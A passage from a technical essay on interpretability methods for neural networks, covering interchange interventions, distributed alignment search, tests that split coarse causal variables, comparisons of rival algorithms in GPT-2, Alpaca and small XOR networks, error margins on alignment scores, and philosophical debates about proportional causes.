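| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The whole passes, and its parts pass alone and together | The network still stores the parts separately at this layer |
| The whole passes, but its parts fail | The network has combined the parts, or the search missed them |
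| The parts pass at an early layer, and only the whole passes later | The network combines the parts between the two layers |
| The parts pass alone but fail together | Something outside the two sites also affects the answer |
| The whole passes on a complete layer but at no smaller site | The pass may only reflect that all information goes through the layer |

The copy of the input ranks highest on most measures of content but does badly on this test. As a single variable, it passes at every layer. But its parts X, Y and Z can't all have separate sites in a layer that holds only their sum. Such a layer is in the same state for the sources (4, 5, 7) and (7, 5, 4), so inserting any given part of that state into the base (1, 2, 3) gives the same answer for both. Swapping X alone should give 9 for the first source and 12 for the second, so at least one of the swaps must fail, whichever site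 the researcher chooses.

### An equality relation and a pair of words

Two experiments by Geiger and colleagues show why the parts of a coarse variable need their own test. The coarse variable scores at or near 100% in both experiments, but the two give opposite results when it is split.

They trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. They then ran DAS for three high-level models. One has a variable for each pair's equality, one has a variable for the left pair only, and one stores only the identity of the first object. With 16 neurons per layer and the largest sites they tried, the scores were:

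| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Equality of the left pair | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The rotation that had found the site of the left pair's equality was kept, and a second rotation was trained inside that site to find one part of the equality, the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 0.51, where chance is 0.50. The identities are present in the input, so the network seems to replace them with equality relations by layer 1. By layer 2 it no longer stores those relations in a form that the search can find.

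The other network was BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and negating both sentences reverses the direction. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first sentence's differing word entails the second's, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions per variable, this algorithm scored 100%.

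BERT may not yet have worked out the relation between the words by layer 9. When Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the relation's site, the site split into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They describe it as a "data structure" that contains two words. Swapping both words together has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the coarse variable passes the alignment test even if the later layers still have to compare the words.

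A split can also pass because the search is powerful. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with a 16-dimensional input. DAS couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Anyone who finds parts inside a very large site should therefore run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape.

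### Two granularities in the name task

*Circuit Condensation* compares a coarse and a fine variable across three versions of GPT-2 small. The task is again to complete a sentence with the name it has not repeated. In 2023, Wang and colleagues worked out an algorithm for this task and assigned roles to 26 of the network's attention heads. In their account, subject-inhibition heads mark the repeated name as the one to avoid, and name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

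The three versions differ in which connections between components are active:

- The unmodified model uses all 2,041 connections.
- The frozen circuit keeps only some of them, without any change to the weights. The removed connections carry activations from a prompt with a different answer.
- The condensed circuit keeps about 58 connections. The method repeatedly removes the weakest connections and trains a small addition to the weights so that the rest reproduce the original outputs. It undoes any step that costs too much accuracy or general language ability.

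The frozen and condensed circuits have about the same accuracy on the task, but the frozen one involves 61 attention heads and the condensed one involves 24. The experiment aligns the algorithm's output variable with the name-mover heads and its intermediate variable with the subject-inhibition heads that feed them. It uses 200 pairs of prompts for each of three random seeds and swaps the same connections in every version.

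| Variable swapped | Condensed | Frozen | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Intermediate | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Intermediate, at heads with no published role | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis from a different task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Alignment on the output variable differs by one percentage point across the three versions, while alignment on the intermediate variable differs by almost 29. The intermediate variable's ranges over three seeds don't overlap: 0.910 to 0.945 for the condensed circuit, 0.715 to 0.740 for the frozen one and 0.640 to 0.650 for the unmodified model. A still coarser variant, which includes everything in the circuit, saturates, and the paper uses it only as a control. A researcher who checked only the output variable would have concluded that the published algorithm describes all three networks almost perfectly.

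The control scores are near zero, so swaps that pass by default contribute little to the finer scores. The score of 0.645 may reflect an incomplete site rather than a wrong variable, because with every connection open, the base's information about the repeated name can reach the output by routes that the swap doesn't change. The score therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is wrong for a third of the prompts.

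Size may explain part of the gap between the two circuits. When the frozen circuit was limited to the same number of connections as the condensed circuit, its accuracy fell to chance for two of the three seeds. For the third seed it still worked and scored 0.845 on the swap, compared with 0.965 for the condensed circuit. The score of 0.930 comes from a retrained network, which the algorithm may fit better because training removed the alternatives.

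### Finding a missing variable by grouping inputs

The procedure so far assumes that the researcher knows which parts to look for. *Bucketing the Good Apples* offers a way to find them from the pattern of failed swaps. It has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be due to an ordinary mistake.
2. Find a site for the coarse variable with an IIA that is better than chance but clearly imperfect.
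3. Draw a graph with one point per input, and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, starting from the ten best-connected inputs, and then look for further groups among the rest.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. It can use labels that a person supplies or features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time.

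A classifier that works on new inputs suggests that the boundary between the groups is not an accident of the sample. The features the classifier relies on may also show what the groups have in common.

The main test is the logic task in which GPT-2 small computes (A and B) or C. Each statement compares a different pair of the prompt's six symbols. A and B are each true when their two symbols differ, and C is true when its two symbols are the same. Each statement is true half the time, and the network is 99.7% accurate on the task. For the hypothesis whose only variable is the answer, DAS finds a site at the last token that aligns almost perfectly, but this result is no more informative than M_XYZ. The earlier site, with an IIA of about 0.78, is at layer 7.

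A site that holds only one part of the answer can look like a slightly noisy copy of the whole answer. The answer is true on 5/8 of inputs, so an intervention that changes nothing scores (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 53%. Suppose the site holds only C. If C is true on the source, which happens half the time, the network and the hypothesis both give "true". Otherwise they agree only when "A and B" has the same value on base and source, which happens on 10/16 of pairs. The expected IIA is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 81%, close to the observed score.

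The grouping separates the inputs by the value of "A and B". In the group where "A and B" is true, successful swaps provide little evidence, because every answer is "true" and no swap within the group should change it. The failed swaps between the groups are the evidence that the site lacks "A and B".

The researchers then made "A and B" a variable and repeated the analysis. DAS found a nearly perfect site for it at layer 7, at a later token, and a weaker one at layer 5. Grouping the inputs by swaps at the weaker site gave a group in which A is always false, which suggested splitting "A and B" into A and B. A direct search matched the results of both passes, finding C at the layer 7 site where the analysis had begun and A at the layer 5 site.

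The recovered formula is therefore (A and B) or C rather than (A or C) and (B or C). The two formulas give the same answer on every input but have different intermediate variables.

The method was less effective in two pretrained language models. The first experiment used Google's small Gemma-2-2B-Instruct model. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list and looks up the name there. The researchers swapped the full state of the final token at layer 15 between pairs drawn from 512 prompts, and the swap succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs.

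The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier given only the position picked out a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found by hand that the positional account fails in the middle of the list. They proposed two more mechanisms, each with its own intermediate variable. One finds the statement by the word in the question, here "cup", and the other stores a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if that name appears in the prompt. People had to supply these variables because the grouping shows only where the positional hypothesis fails.

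In the search for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, only about 10% of pairs were connected. The cities outside the English and Spanish groups formed a diffuse remainder with very low IIA. Sparse autoencoder features reproduced the division with 90% accuracy but were only loosely related to the languages. Here the grouping was a reason to reject the site, but it did not suggest a finer variable.

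*Bucketing the Good Apples* states that its method depends on a task and a starting hypothesis, and calls it a "structured program search". Most of its hypotheses have a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up until no large group passes.

### Larger swaps and more comparisons

Testing several parts together is stricter than testing one, so the number of parts swapped at once can change the result. Asiaee measured this in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), using a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. In each test, every unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from a second image.

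| How the smaller network was built | 10% of units swapped on average | 50% of units swapped on average |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

When few units are swapped, even a random choice of units looks like a faithful simplification, but when half are swapped, none of the three reaches 0.90. Asiaee recommends reporting both weak and strong interventions. A low score under strong interventions does not always reflect a flaw in the high-level model, because a layer that combines activations from two images may be in a state that never occurs in normal use.

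Refinement also multiplies the number of scores, and a researcher who reports the best of many will tend to overstate it. To estimate one IIA to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to test

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

randomly chosen pairs. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, this is 738. The addition experiment involved seven models, 12 layers and three sizes of subspace, or 252 scores. Asiaee's simplest correction divides δ by the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement to 1,844 pairs per score if all 252 margins are to hold at once. That is affordable, but the pairs have to be new ones that the search for the sites did not use, and the researcher has to fix their number in advance. Asiaee also gives wider margins that remain valid when someone checks the results along the way and stops early.

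### Where to stop, and what a failure refutes

One objection is that refinement has no natural stopping point, because each step of an algorithm may itself have an algorithm. Splitting the variables of a given algorithm ends at the inputs, since it has finitely many steps. But a step such as X + Y could use a lookup table or add separate digits with a carry, and each method would introduce new variables. Someone who keeps refining will eventually reach single neurons, where the high-level model is an exact copy of the network and explains nothing.

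This is a fair objection to treating refinement as a search for the one right level of detail, but it matters less if the purpose is to find out whether a perfect score is informative. M_XYZ can't fail when aligned with a complete layer, but its split into X + Y and Z can, so testing even one split provides evidence that is missing from the coarse score. How much further to refine the model depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know the order of the additions can stop once the scores for X + Y and Y + Z differ, without asking how the network adds two digits.

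The failure of a finer model also doesn't refute the coarser one. If a fine model aligns exactly with the network, so do its exact coarsenings, but the converse doesn't hold. In the equality network, the variable for the first object's identity fails to align at layer 1 because the network has already replaced that identity with something more abstract. The coarse variable is the correct description there, and the failure of its parts is evidence for it.

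A failed split at one layer therefore has to be interpreted alongside the results at other layers. The network can still have a variable for X + Y at layer 7 even if X and Y have no separate sites there. But if no layer has sites for X and Y, that is evidence against the claim that the network computes X + Y from them, provided that the search could have found such sites. The addition task allows a check on the search because the three numbers are separate input tokens. If a search fails to find X before the first layer, it is too weak for its failures at later layers to count as evidence.

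## Comparing the model with rivals of similar complexity

If M_XY scores 90% at some layer, the score alone doesn't show whether the network adds X and Y first. Testing other models of similar complexity can help, such as M_YZ, which adds Y and Z first. If M_YZ scores only 15%, the experiment gives a reason to prefer M_XY, but if it also scores 90%, the experiment doesn't favor either order of addition.

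### What a fair comparison holds fixed

IIA depends on several choices besides the high-level model, and any of them can make one model look better than another. A fair comparison keeps the following the same:

- **The number of variables and values.** P has 19 possible values in both M_XY and M_YZ, so a site has to carry equally many distinctions in either case.
- **The size and location of the site.** A complete layer carries everything the later layers receive, while a subspace of 64 dimensions may not.
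- **The fitting procedure.** DAS searches for a separate site for each model, so each score is the best that the search could find. A model that gets more training examples or more restarts has an advantage.
- **The test pairs.** Both models need the same pairs, and neither search should have used them.

M_XY and M_YZ are easy to match in complexity because exchanging X and Z turns one into the other. Most rival models don't have this symmetry.

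### Pairs on which the rivals disagree

Write ΔX for the source's X minus the base's X, and define ΔY and ΔZ in the same way. Swapping P changes the predicted answer by the total change in the numbers that P depends on. If f(b) is the right answer for the base, then

M_XY predicts f(b) + ΔX + ΔY

M_YZ predicts f(b) + ΔY + ΔZ

The two predictions are equal exactly when ΔX = ΔZ. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, X and Z both rise by 3, and both models predict 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, Z rises by 4, so M_XY still predicts 12 but M_YZ predicts 13. Only the second swap can provide evidence for one model over the other.

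Over all million pairs, ΔX = ΔZ on 6.7%, so random sampling separates these two models well. A careless method of generating sources might fail to separate them. For example, if a researcher makes each source by adding the same number to all three of the base's numbers, as in going from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), then M_XY, M_YZ and M_XZ give the same answer on every pair. M_X, M_Y and M_Z also agree with one another. The experiment could then show how many of the numbers a site carries, but not which ones.

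A well-chosen source does much better. Going from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 4, 7) changes the three numbers by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these has a different total:

| Model | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| No effect | 6 |
| M_X | 7 |
| M_Y | 8 |
| M_XY | 9 |
| M_Z | 10 |
| M_XZ | 11 |
| M_YZ | 12 |
| M_XYZ | 13 |

One swap therefore separates all seven models from one another and from a site that does nothing.

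Separating pairs matter more in tasks with few possible answers. Suppose two models of a yes/no task are aligned to the same site in the network and disagree on 10% of random pairs, which are the separating pairs. On the other 90%, the network's answer matches both models or neither, so those pairs don't affect the difference in their scores. If the network matches the better model on 80% of the separating pairs and the worse one on 20%, their IIAs differ by 60 percentage points on the separating pairs, but by only 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, on all pairs.

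### When both rivals score perfectly

If researchers test M_XY and M_YZ at the same site, the network can match at most one of them on each separating pair. Their IIAs therefore add up to at most 106.7%. If M_XY scores 90%, M_YZ can't score above 16.7%.

This limit doesn't apply when each model has its own site. Suppose a layer still stores X, Y and Z separately. Then M_XY scores 100% at a site that holds X and Y, and M_YZ scores 100% at a site that holds Y and Z. Better test pairs wouldn't break the tie, which suggests that the layer has not yet added anything.

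If the layer stores only X + Y and Z, the tie between M_XY and M_YZ can't occur. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) leave such a layer in the same state, so an intervention at any site in it gives the same output for both. But with the base (1, 2, 3), M_YZ predicts 13 for the first source and 12 for the second, so at least one prediction must be wrong. A clearly higher score for M_XY than for M_YZ is therefore better evidence that the layer has already added X and Y than a high score for M_XY alone.

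M_XYZ can also win such comparisons. Consider a rival in which P = X + 2Y and the output is P − Y + Z. This rival computes every sum correctly, and its P has 28 possible values, as in M_XYZ. If M_XYZ is aligned with a complete layer, it beats or ties this rival on every accurate network, including one that computes X + 2Y. A model can therefore beat rivals of similar complexity and still be trivial. A comparison is informative only if each model would lose on some network that performs the task. The comparison between M_XY and M_YZ meets this condition, because a network that adds Y and Z first would reverse the result.

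### Four models of a price task

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of rival algorithms in a large language model, Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and is based on Meta's LLaMA. They gave Alpaca the price of an item and asked it to say yes only if the price was between two given amounts. It answered 85% of these questions correctly.

They proposed four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

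- Left Boundary has a yes/no variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The output rule also checks the upper limit.
- Left and Right Boundary has a yes/no variable for each limit.
- Mid-point Distance has a variable for the midpoint of the range. The output is "yes" if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the length of the range.
- Bracket Identity has a variable that stores both limits.

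Two swaps can separate the three models. In both, the base has the range 2.00 to 6.00 and the price 5.00, and the source has the range 5.50 to 8.00. The source's price is 3.00 in the first swap and 6.00 in the second. Left Boundary predicts "no" for the first, because 3.00 is below the source's lower limit, and "yes" for the second. Mid-point Distance predicts "yes" for both, since 5.00 is within 2.00 of the source's midpoint, 6.75. Bracket Identity predicts "no" for both, since 5.00 is outside the source's range.

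Wu and colleagues used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price onwards. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The counts of values below assume prices in whole cents.

| Model | Possible values | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
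|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 2 | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 2 for each variable | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | about 1,500 | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | about 250,000 | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The gap is wider when we correct the IIAs for the random rotation in the same way we corrected for the do-nothing baseline. The scores become 0.80, 0.72, 0.25 and 0.30.

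Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two limits separately. They also show that the alignments for the boundary models carry over to new conditions. An alignment for Left Boundary trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. For Left and Right Boundary, IIA was still 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False".

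The comparison was not entirely fair to Bracket Identity. The two limits come before the price in the prompt, but the search covered only tokens from the price onwards. The swap leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers can read the limits from them. The low score is therefore evidence that the network does not store the range at the tested tokens, but it might store it elsewhere. Bracket Identity also needs a site that can carry far more values than the model it was compared with.

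The small lead of Left Boundary over Left and Right Boundary doesn't show that Alpaca ignores the upper limit. Left Boundary is Left and Right Boundary with one variable removed, and a coarser model can score higher just because it allows fewer swaps. Wu and colleagues also note that aligning several variables at once is harder. Each score is the best across the layers, tokens and three random seeds they tried, which tends to make it somewhat too high.

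### How many algorithms fit one small network

Wu and colleagues chose their four candidates by hand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could test every candidate up to a certain size. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true.

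One study listed all 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep, leaving out versions that only reorder a gate's inputs. It tested every way of matching each formula's intermediate steps with groups of neurons, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

In one network, four of the 56 formulas passed. All 56 compute the same function, so IIA rejected 52 models that a test of the network's answers could not have rejected. But it didn't leave a unique winner. Two of the four are:

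- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These two formulas describe the same computation. Each depends on whether A and B are both true and whether at least one of them is, and they differ only in which value of each variable they label "true". The other two formulas are also relabelings of each other, and they add a redundant second check of "A or B" to the same computation. Apart from labels, then, there are only two algorithms, and we would choose the shorter one if we prefer simplicity.

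Choosing the simplest model still doesn't tell us where in the network the algorithm is. In the shorter formula, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can represent "A or B", and both choices give a perfect score with the same number of neurons. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect alignments, with some for each algorithm. Across their basic experiments, networks on average matched 2.7 algorithms and had 9.9 perfect alignments in total. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment.

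These networks are a hard case for IIA because rival algorithms can give different answers in only a few cases. Two yes/no inputs allow only four combinations and 16 ordered pairs of combinations, and the answer has only two values. The number of alignments fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logical functions at once. It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models, which have many more possible inputs but also many more possible sites. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

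### Untrained networks as a control

DAS can sometimes find alignments even in an untrained network, so Wu and colleagues repeated their search on the first layer of an untrained LLaMA of the same size as Alpaca. The best alignment scored 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. Its score fell to 0% in every test of new conditions and on a second untrained network with different random weights. The alignments in Alpaca carried over to new conditions, so they are unlikely to be accidents of this kind.

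The control works less well with more flexible mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping aligns any algorithm with any network that solves the task. Its experiments replace the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. With this change, IIA reached nearly 100% on untrained language models in the task of completing a sentence with the right name. In the hierarchical equality task, it rose above 80% on an untrained network for the algorithm that computes both equalities. The exception was the algorithm that copies the first object, for which IIA stayed near 50%, or chance, even on a trained network. Follow-up experiments suggest that the mapping had too little capacity, because the network's hidden states seem to encode the first object's identity. If so, giving every rival the same fitting procedure may still disadvantage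 one that needs a more complicated mapping.

Comparison with an untrained network doesn't show that M_XYZ is trivial. If M_XYZ is aligned with a complete layer, its IIA equals the network's accuracy, which is close to zero before training and 100% afterwards, so M_XYZ does very well on this control. The control detects mappings that are too flexible, but not high-level models that contain too little structure.

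### Measuring complexity

To match rivals for complexity, we have to measure it, and different measures rank the models differently. The table compares three, using the addition task. The last column gives the number of entries needed to write the rules for P and for the output as lookup tables.

| Model | Values of P | Additions | Entries in lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_X | 10 | 2 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |
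| M_XY or M_YZ | 19 | 2 | 100 + 190 = 290 |
| M_XYZ | 28 | 2 | 1,000 + 28 = 1,028 |
| Copy of the input | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 |

M_X has the fewest values, M_XY and M_YZ have the smallest lookup tables, and all the models use the same number of additions. M_XY's tables are small because it divides the task into two steps that each need only part of the information. Someone who wants to reward a model for breaking up a computation might prefer to compare table sizes, but that is a choice about what explanations should do.

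Description length, the length of a model's shortest complete description in some fixed language, still depends on the choice of language, though it seems less arbitrary. XOR takes one symbol in a language that includes it, but several in a language with only AND, OR and NOT. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But high-level models are so short that this constant can easily be larger than the differences in length between them.

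It is also unclear whether to count the alignment as part of a high-level model's complexity. The rotation for Alpaca has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million parameters, while each high-level model fits in a sentence. If we count both, the alignment makes up almost all of the total. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that researchers who trained probes faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy. They tried description length, among other solutions, but never settled the question.

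Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity should decide between explanations, and ask why one extra node should rule out a different explanation. This objection is convincing when two models have similar scores and one is slightly more complex. It matters less when one model scores higher and is simpler by every measure, or when the rivals are mirror images like M_XY and M_YZ, because the researcher doesn't have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Other comparisons are more informative if the researcher reports scores and complexities separately.

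### Error bounds on the difference

A difference between two scores may be due to the sample of test pairs, so it needs a margin of error just as a single score does. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, gives a single score a margin of 1.9 percentage points for 5,000 pairs at 95% confidence if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. The simplest margin that allows early stopping is, after n pairs,

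√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

With δ = 0.05, this gives 4.6 points after 5,000 pairs.

To compare two models, Asiaee tests both on the same pairs and calculates a margin of error for the average difference. In an experiment with handwritten digits, where half the units were swapped on average, a network that merged units using learned linear maps did 3.3 points better than one that kept randomly chosen units. The simple method gave a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been due to chance. A more efficient method gave a margin of 1.6 points, narrow enough to establish a difference.

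The more efficient method works like a series of bets. To rule out a candidate value m for the true score, one starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new result Bₜ:

K(m) = Π ( 1 + λₜ(Bₜ − m) )

The stake λₜ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true score, the bets are fair, so the capital is unlikely ever to grow much. One can reject m at 95% confidence once the capital reaches 20. The method helps most when results vary little. In one test with few units swapped, it needed 64 pairs to certify a score of at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,141.

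Choosing separating pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed even further. In the yes/no example above, the models differ by 6 points on random pairs and by 60 on separating pairs. With the simple margin and a fixed number of pairs, detecting the difference takes about 2,050 random pairs or 21 separating ones. The score on separating pairs is not the IIA over all pairs, so a researcher should report both. Asiaee's method oversamples informative swaps but gives them less weight, which keeps the quantity being estimated the same. This helped to find failures, but in one case it doubled the number of pairs needed to certify a score that was already high.

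None of these margins measures how much a high-level model describes. If M_XYZ is aligned with a complete layer, every result is a success. Asiaee's method caps the stake at ½, so each success multiplies the capital bet against a true score of 90% by at most 1.05, and 62 successes are enough to reach 20. The method would therefore certify M_XYZ about as quickly as it can certify any model. Asiaee says that the framework solves the problem of estimating a score from limited data but does not settle whether the high-level model captures the causal structure of interest.

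### A rival missing from the list

The model that wins a comparison may still be wrong, because the comparison may not have included the right algorithm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the models they thought of.

This has happened with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, an algorithm now known as Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. One of them also placed the numbers on a circle but used a different algorithm, called Pizza. Pizza averages the two numbers' positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the answer from the direction of that point.

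For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give each possible answer c a score of

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. They differ only in the first factor of Pizza, which depends on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the center and has no direction. The factor is zero, and Pizza can't choose an answer. Clock has no such difficulty, so inputs on opposite sides of the circle separate the two algorithms.

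Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and compared the Clock and Pizza formulas with the network's scores for all 59³ combinations of a, b and c. Clock explained about 75% of the variance and Pizza about 99%. A researcher who knew only Clock would have found the expected circle and a fairly good fit, and might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

A comparison therefore supports only the claim that one model describes the network better than the others tested. If the best model's score falls short of perfect by more than the network's own mistakes explain, researchers have reason to look for another candidate, and the inputs on which the model fails may suggest one. For small enough tasks, researchers can also test every model up to a given size, as Méloux and colleagues did, so that any missing rival must be more complex.

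A perfect score limits which rivals the comparison could have missed. Suppose a model with one intermediate variable, P, matches the network on every pair of base and source inputs at some site, and a rival with its own variable, P′, does the same at that site. If two sources have the same value of P, swapping from either gives the same answer on every base. Since the rival also matches the network, any difference in P′ between those two sources never affects the answer. The same holds with P and P′ exchanged. If we remove all distinctions that never affect the answer, P and P′ sort the inputs into the same groups and differ only in their labels.

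If M_XY scores 100% over all pairs, any rival that does equally well at that site must also have a variable that is equivalent to X + Y. The rival could still compute X + Y differently, for example with a lookup table instead of a carry. The argument doesn't apply to a score of 90%, because another model might be right on the remaining 10%.

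## When a coarse model is a good explanation

Tests on a network can show that M_XYZ contains little information about what happens between input and output, but that alone doesn't make it a bad explanation, because good explanations often leave out most of a mechanism. Whether M_XYZ explains anything depends on what we require of an explanation and which question we want it to answer.

### The argument that a trivial model explains nothing

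The case against M_XYZ has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a network's behavior is to answer questions about what would happen if something were different.
2. M_XYZ answers such questions only for changes to the input.
3. The researcher asked what happens inside the network.
4. M_XYZ therefore leaves the researcher's question unanswered.

The idea that explaining means answering what-if questions comes from interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation and explanation. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) adopts a common version, in which one generalization has more explanatory power than another if it can answer a wider range of these questions, while acknowledging that other accounts may lead to different results. This version is too strong for the case against M_XYZ, because it would make an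 exact copy of GPT-2 small the best explanation of the network. The copy answers every question that any high-level model of the network can answer, and many more. The case against M_XYZ needs only the weaker claim that an explanation has to answer some what-if question about the thing we want to explain.

At a complete layer, M_XYZ describes only how the network responds to changes in the input, because a swap there just repeats the run on the source input. At the smaller sites that Pîslar and colleagues used, tests of M_XYZ also established whether such a site is enough to determine the network's answer.

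The premise about what the researcher asked is true of some researchers and false of others. Suppose the network has answered 16 to the input (4, 5, 7), and M_XYZ is aligned with a complete layer:

| Question | Answer from M_XYZ |
|---|---|
| Why did the network answer 16 and not 15? | The three numbers add up to 16 |
| What would it answer if Z were 8? | 17 |
| Would it matter if X and Z changed places? | No |
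| Does it add X and Y before it adds Z? | None |
| What would it answer if only its stored value of Z changed to 3? | None |

Saying that M_XYZ "explains nothing" is therefore too strong. We can use it to answer questions about how the output depends on the input, but the model with no intermediate variable works equally well for this, so P contributes nothing. The argument does succeed for most people who run interchange interventions, because they usually want to understand the mechanism and could answer the other questions with less effort from ordinary runs.

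### How much detail a cause should have

Philosophers of causation defend coarse explanations by arguing that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires. *Proportionality* (2021) gives an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The claim that the target's scarlet color caused her to peck is too specific, because it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo holds that the claim that its red color caused her to peck is at least preferable, and that in this case the claim about scarlet is false.

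*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that fails to fit into a round hole because of their shapes. A description of their exact physical makeup would miss this reason, since a peg with the same shape but a different makeup wouldn't fit either.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, condenses Woodward's definition of proportionality into a one-to-one relationship between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. M_XYZ does very well by this standard because its P has 28 values, one for each answer. A copy of the input has 1,000 values, 75 of which lead to the answer 16, so it is too specific, just as "scarlet" is. Entropy and information loss rank these two models in the opposite order.

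The ranking depends on which effect we want to explain. Suppose the effect is the answer we get after replacing only the value of Z in the base (1, 2, 3) with its value from a source. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (7, 5, 4) have the same sum, but the first should give 10 and the second 7. The proportional cause of this effect is therefore Z, not the sum.

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality either doesn't determine a level of detail or leads to one that is far too general. It doesn't determine one if we can pick any two values for the cause, because "scarlet rather than cyan" matches "peck rather than not peck" one to one, just as "red rather than not red" does. To favor red, we could require the cause's values to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck. But a real pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum.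 The best cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which tells us very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

M_XYZ has the same form, since "the sum is 16" groups all 75 inputs that lead to the answer 16. It seems less absurd only because we can describe the group with a short rule, addition. Suppose a network labels photographs, and P holds the label. The cause of the answer "cat" is then that the photograph is one of those the network labels "cat". This cause is perfectly proportional but explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall mentions a famous explanation of this kind that Molière mocked, in which opium makes people drowsy because it has a "virtus dormitiva", a power to make people sleep.

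Defenders of proportionality have tried to limit which variables count. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes proposals to favor natural properties, or causes whose instances resemble one another. Woodward appeals instead to how scientists choose variables. Two factors should be separate variables if they act through distinct pathways and we can change either factor without changing the other, so food and a red target shouldn't share a variable. This principle also counts against M_XYZ when a layer stores X + Y and Z at separate sites, because a researcher can swap either one alone. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that the principle still needs precise criteria for when pathways are distinct.

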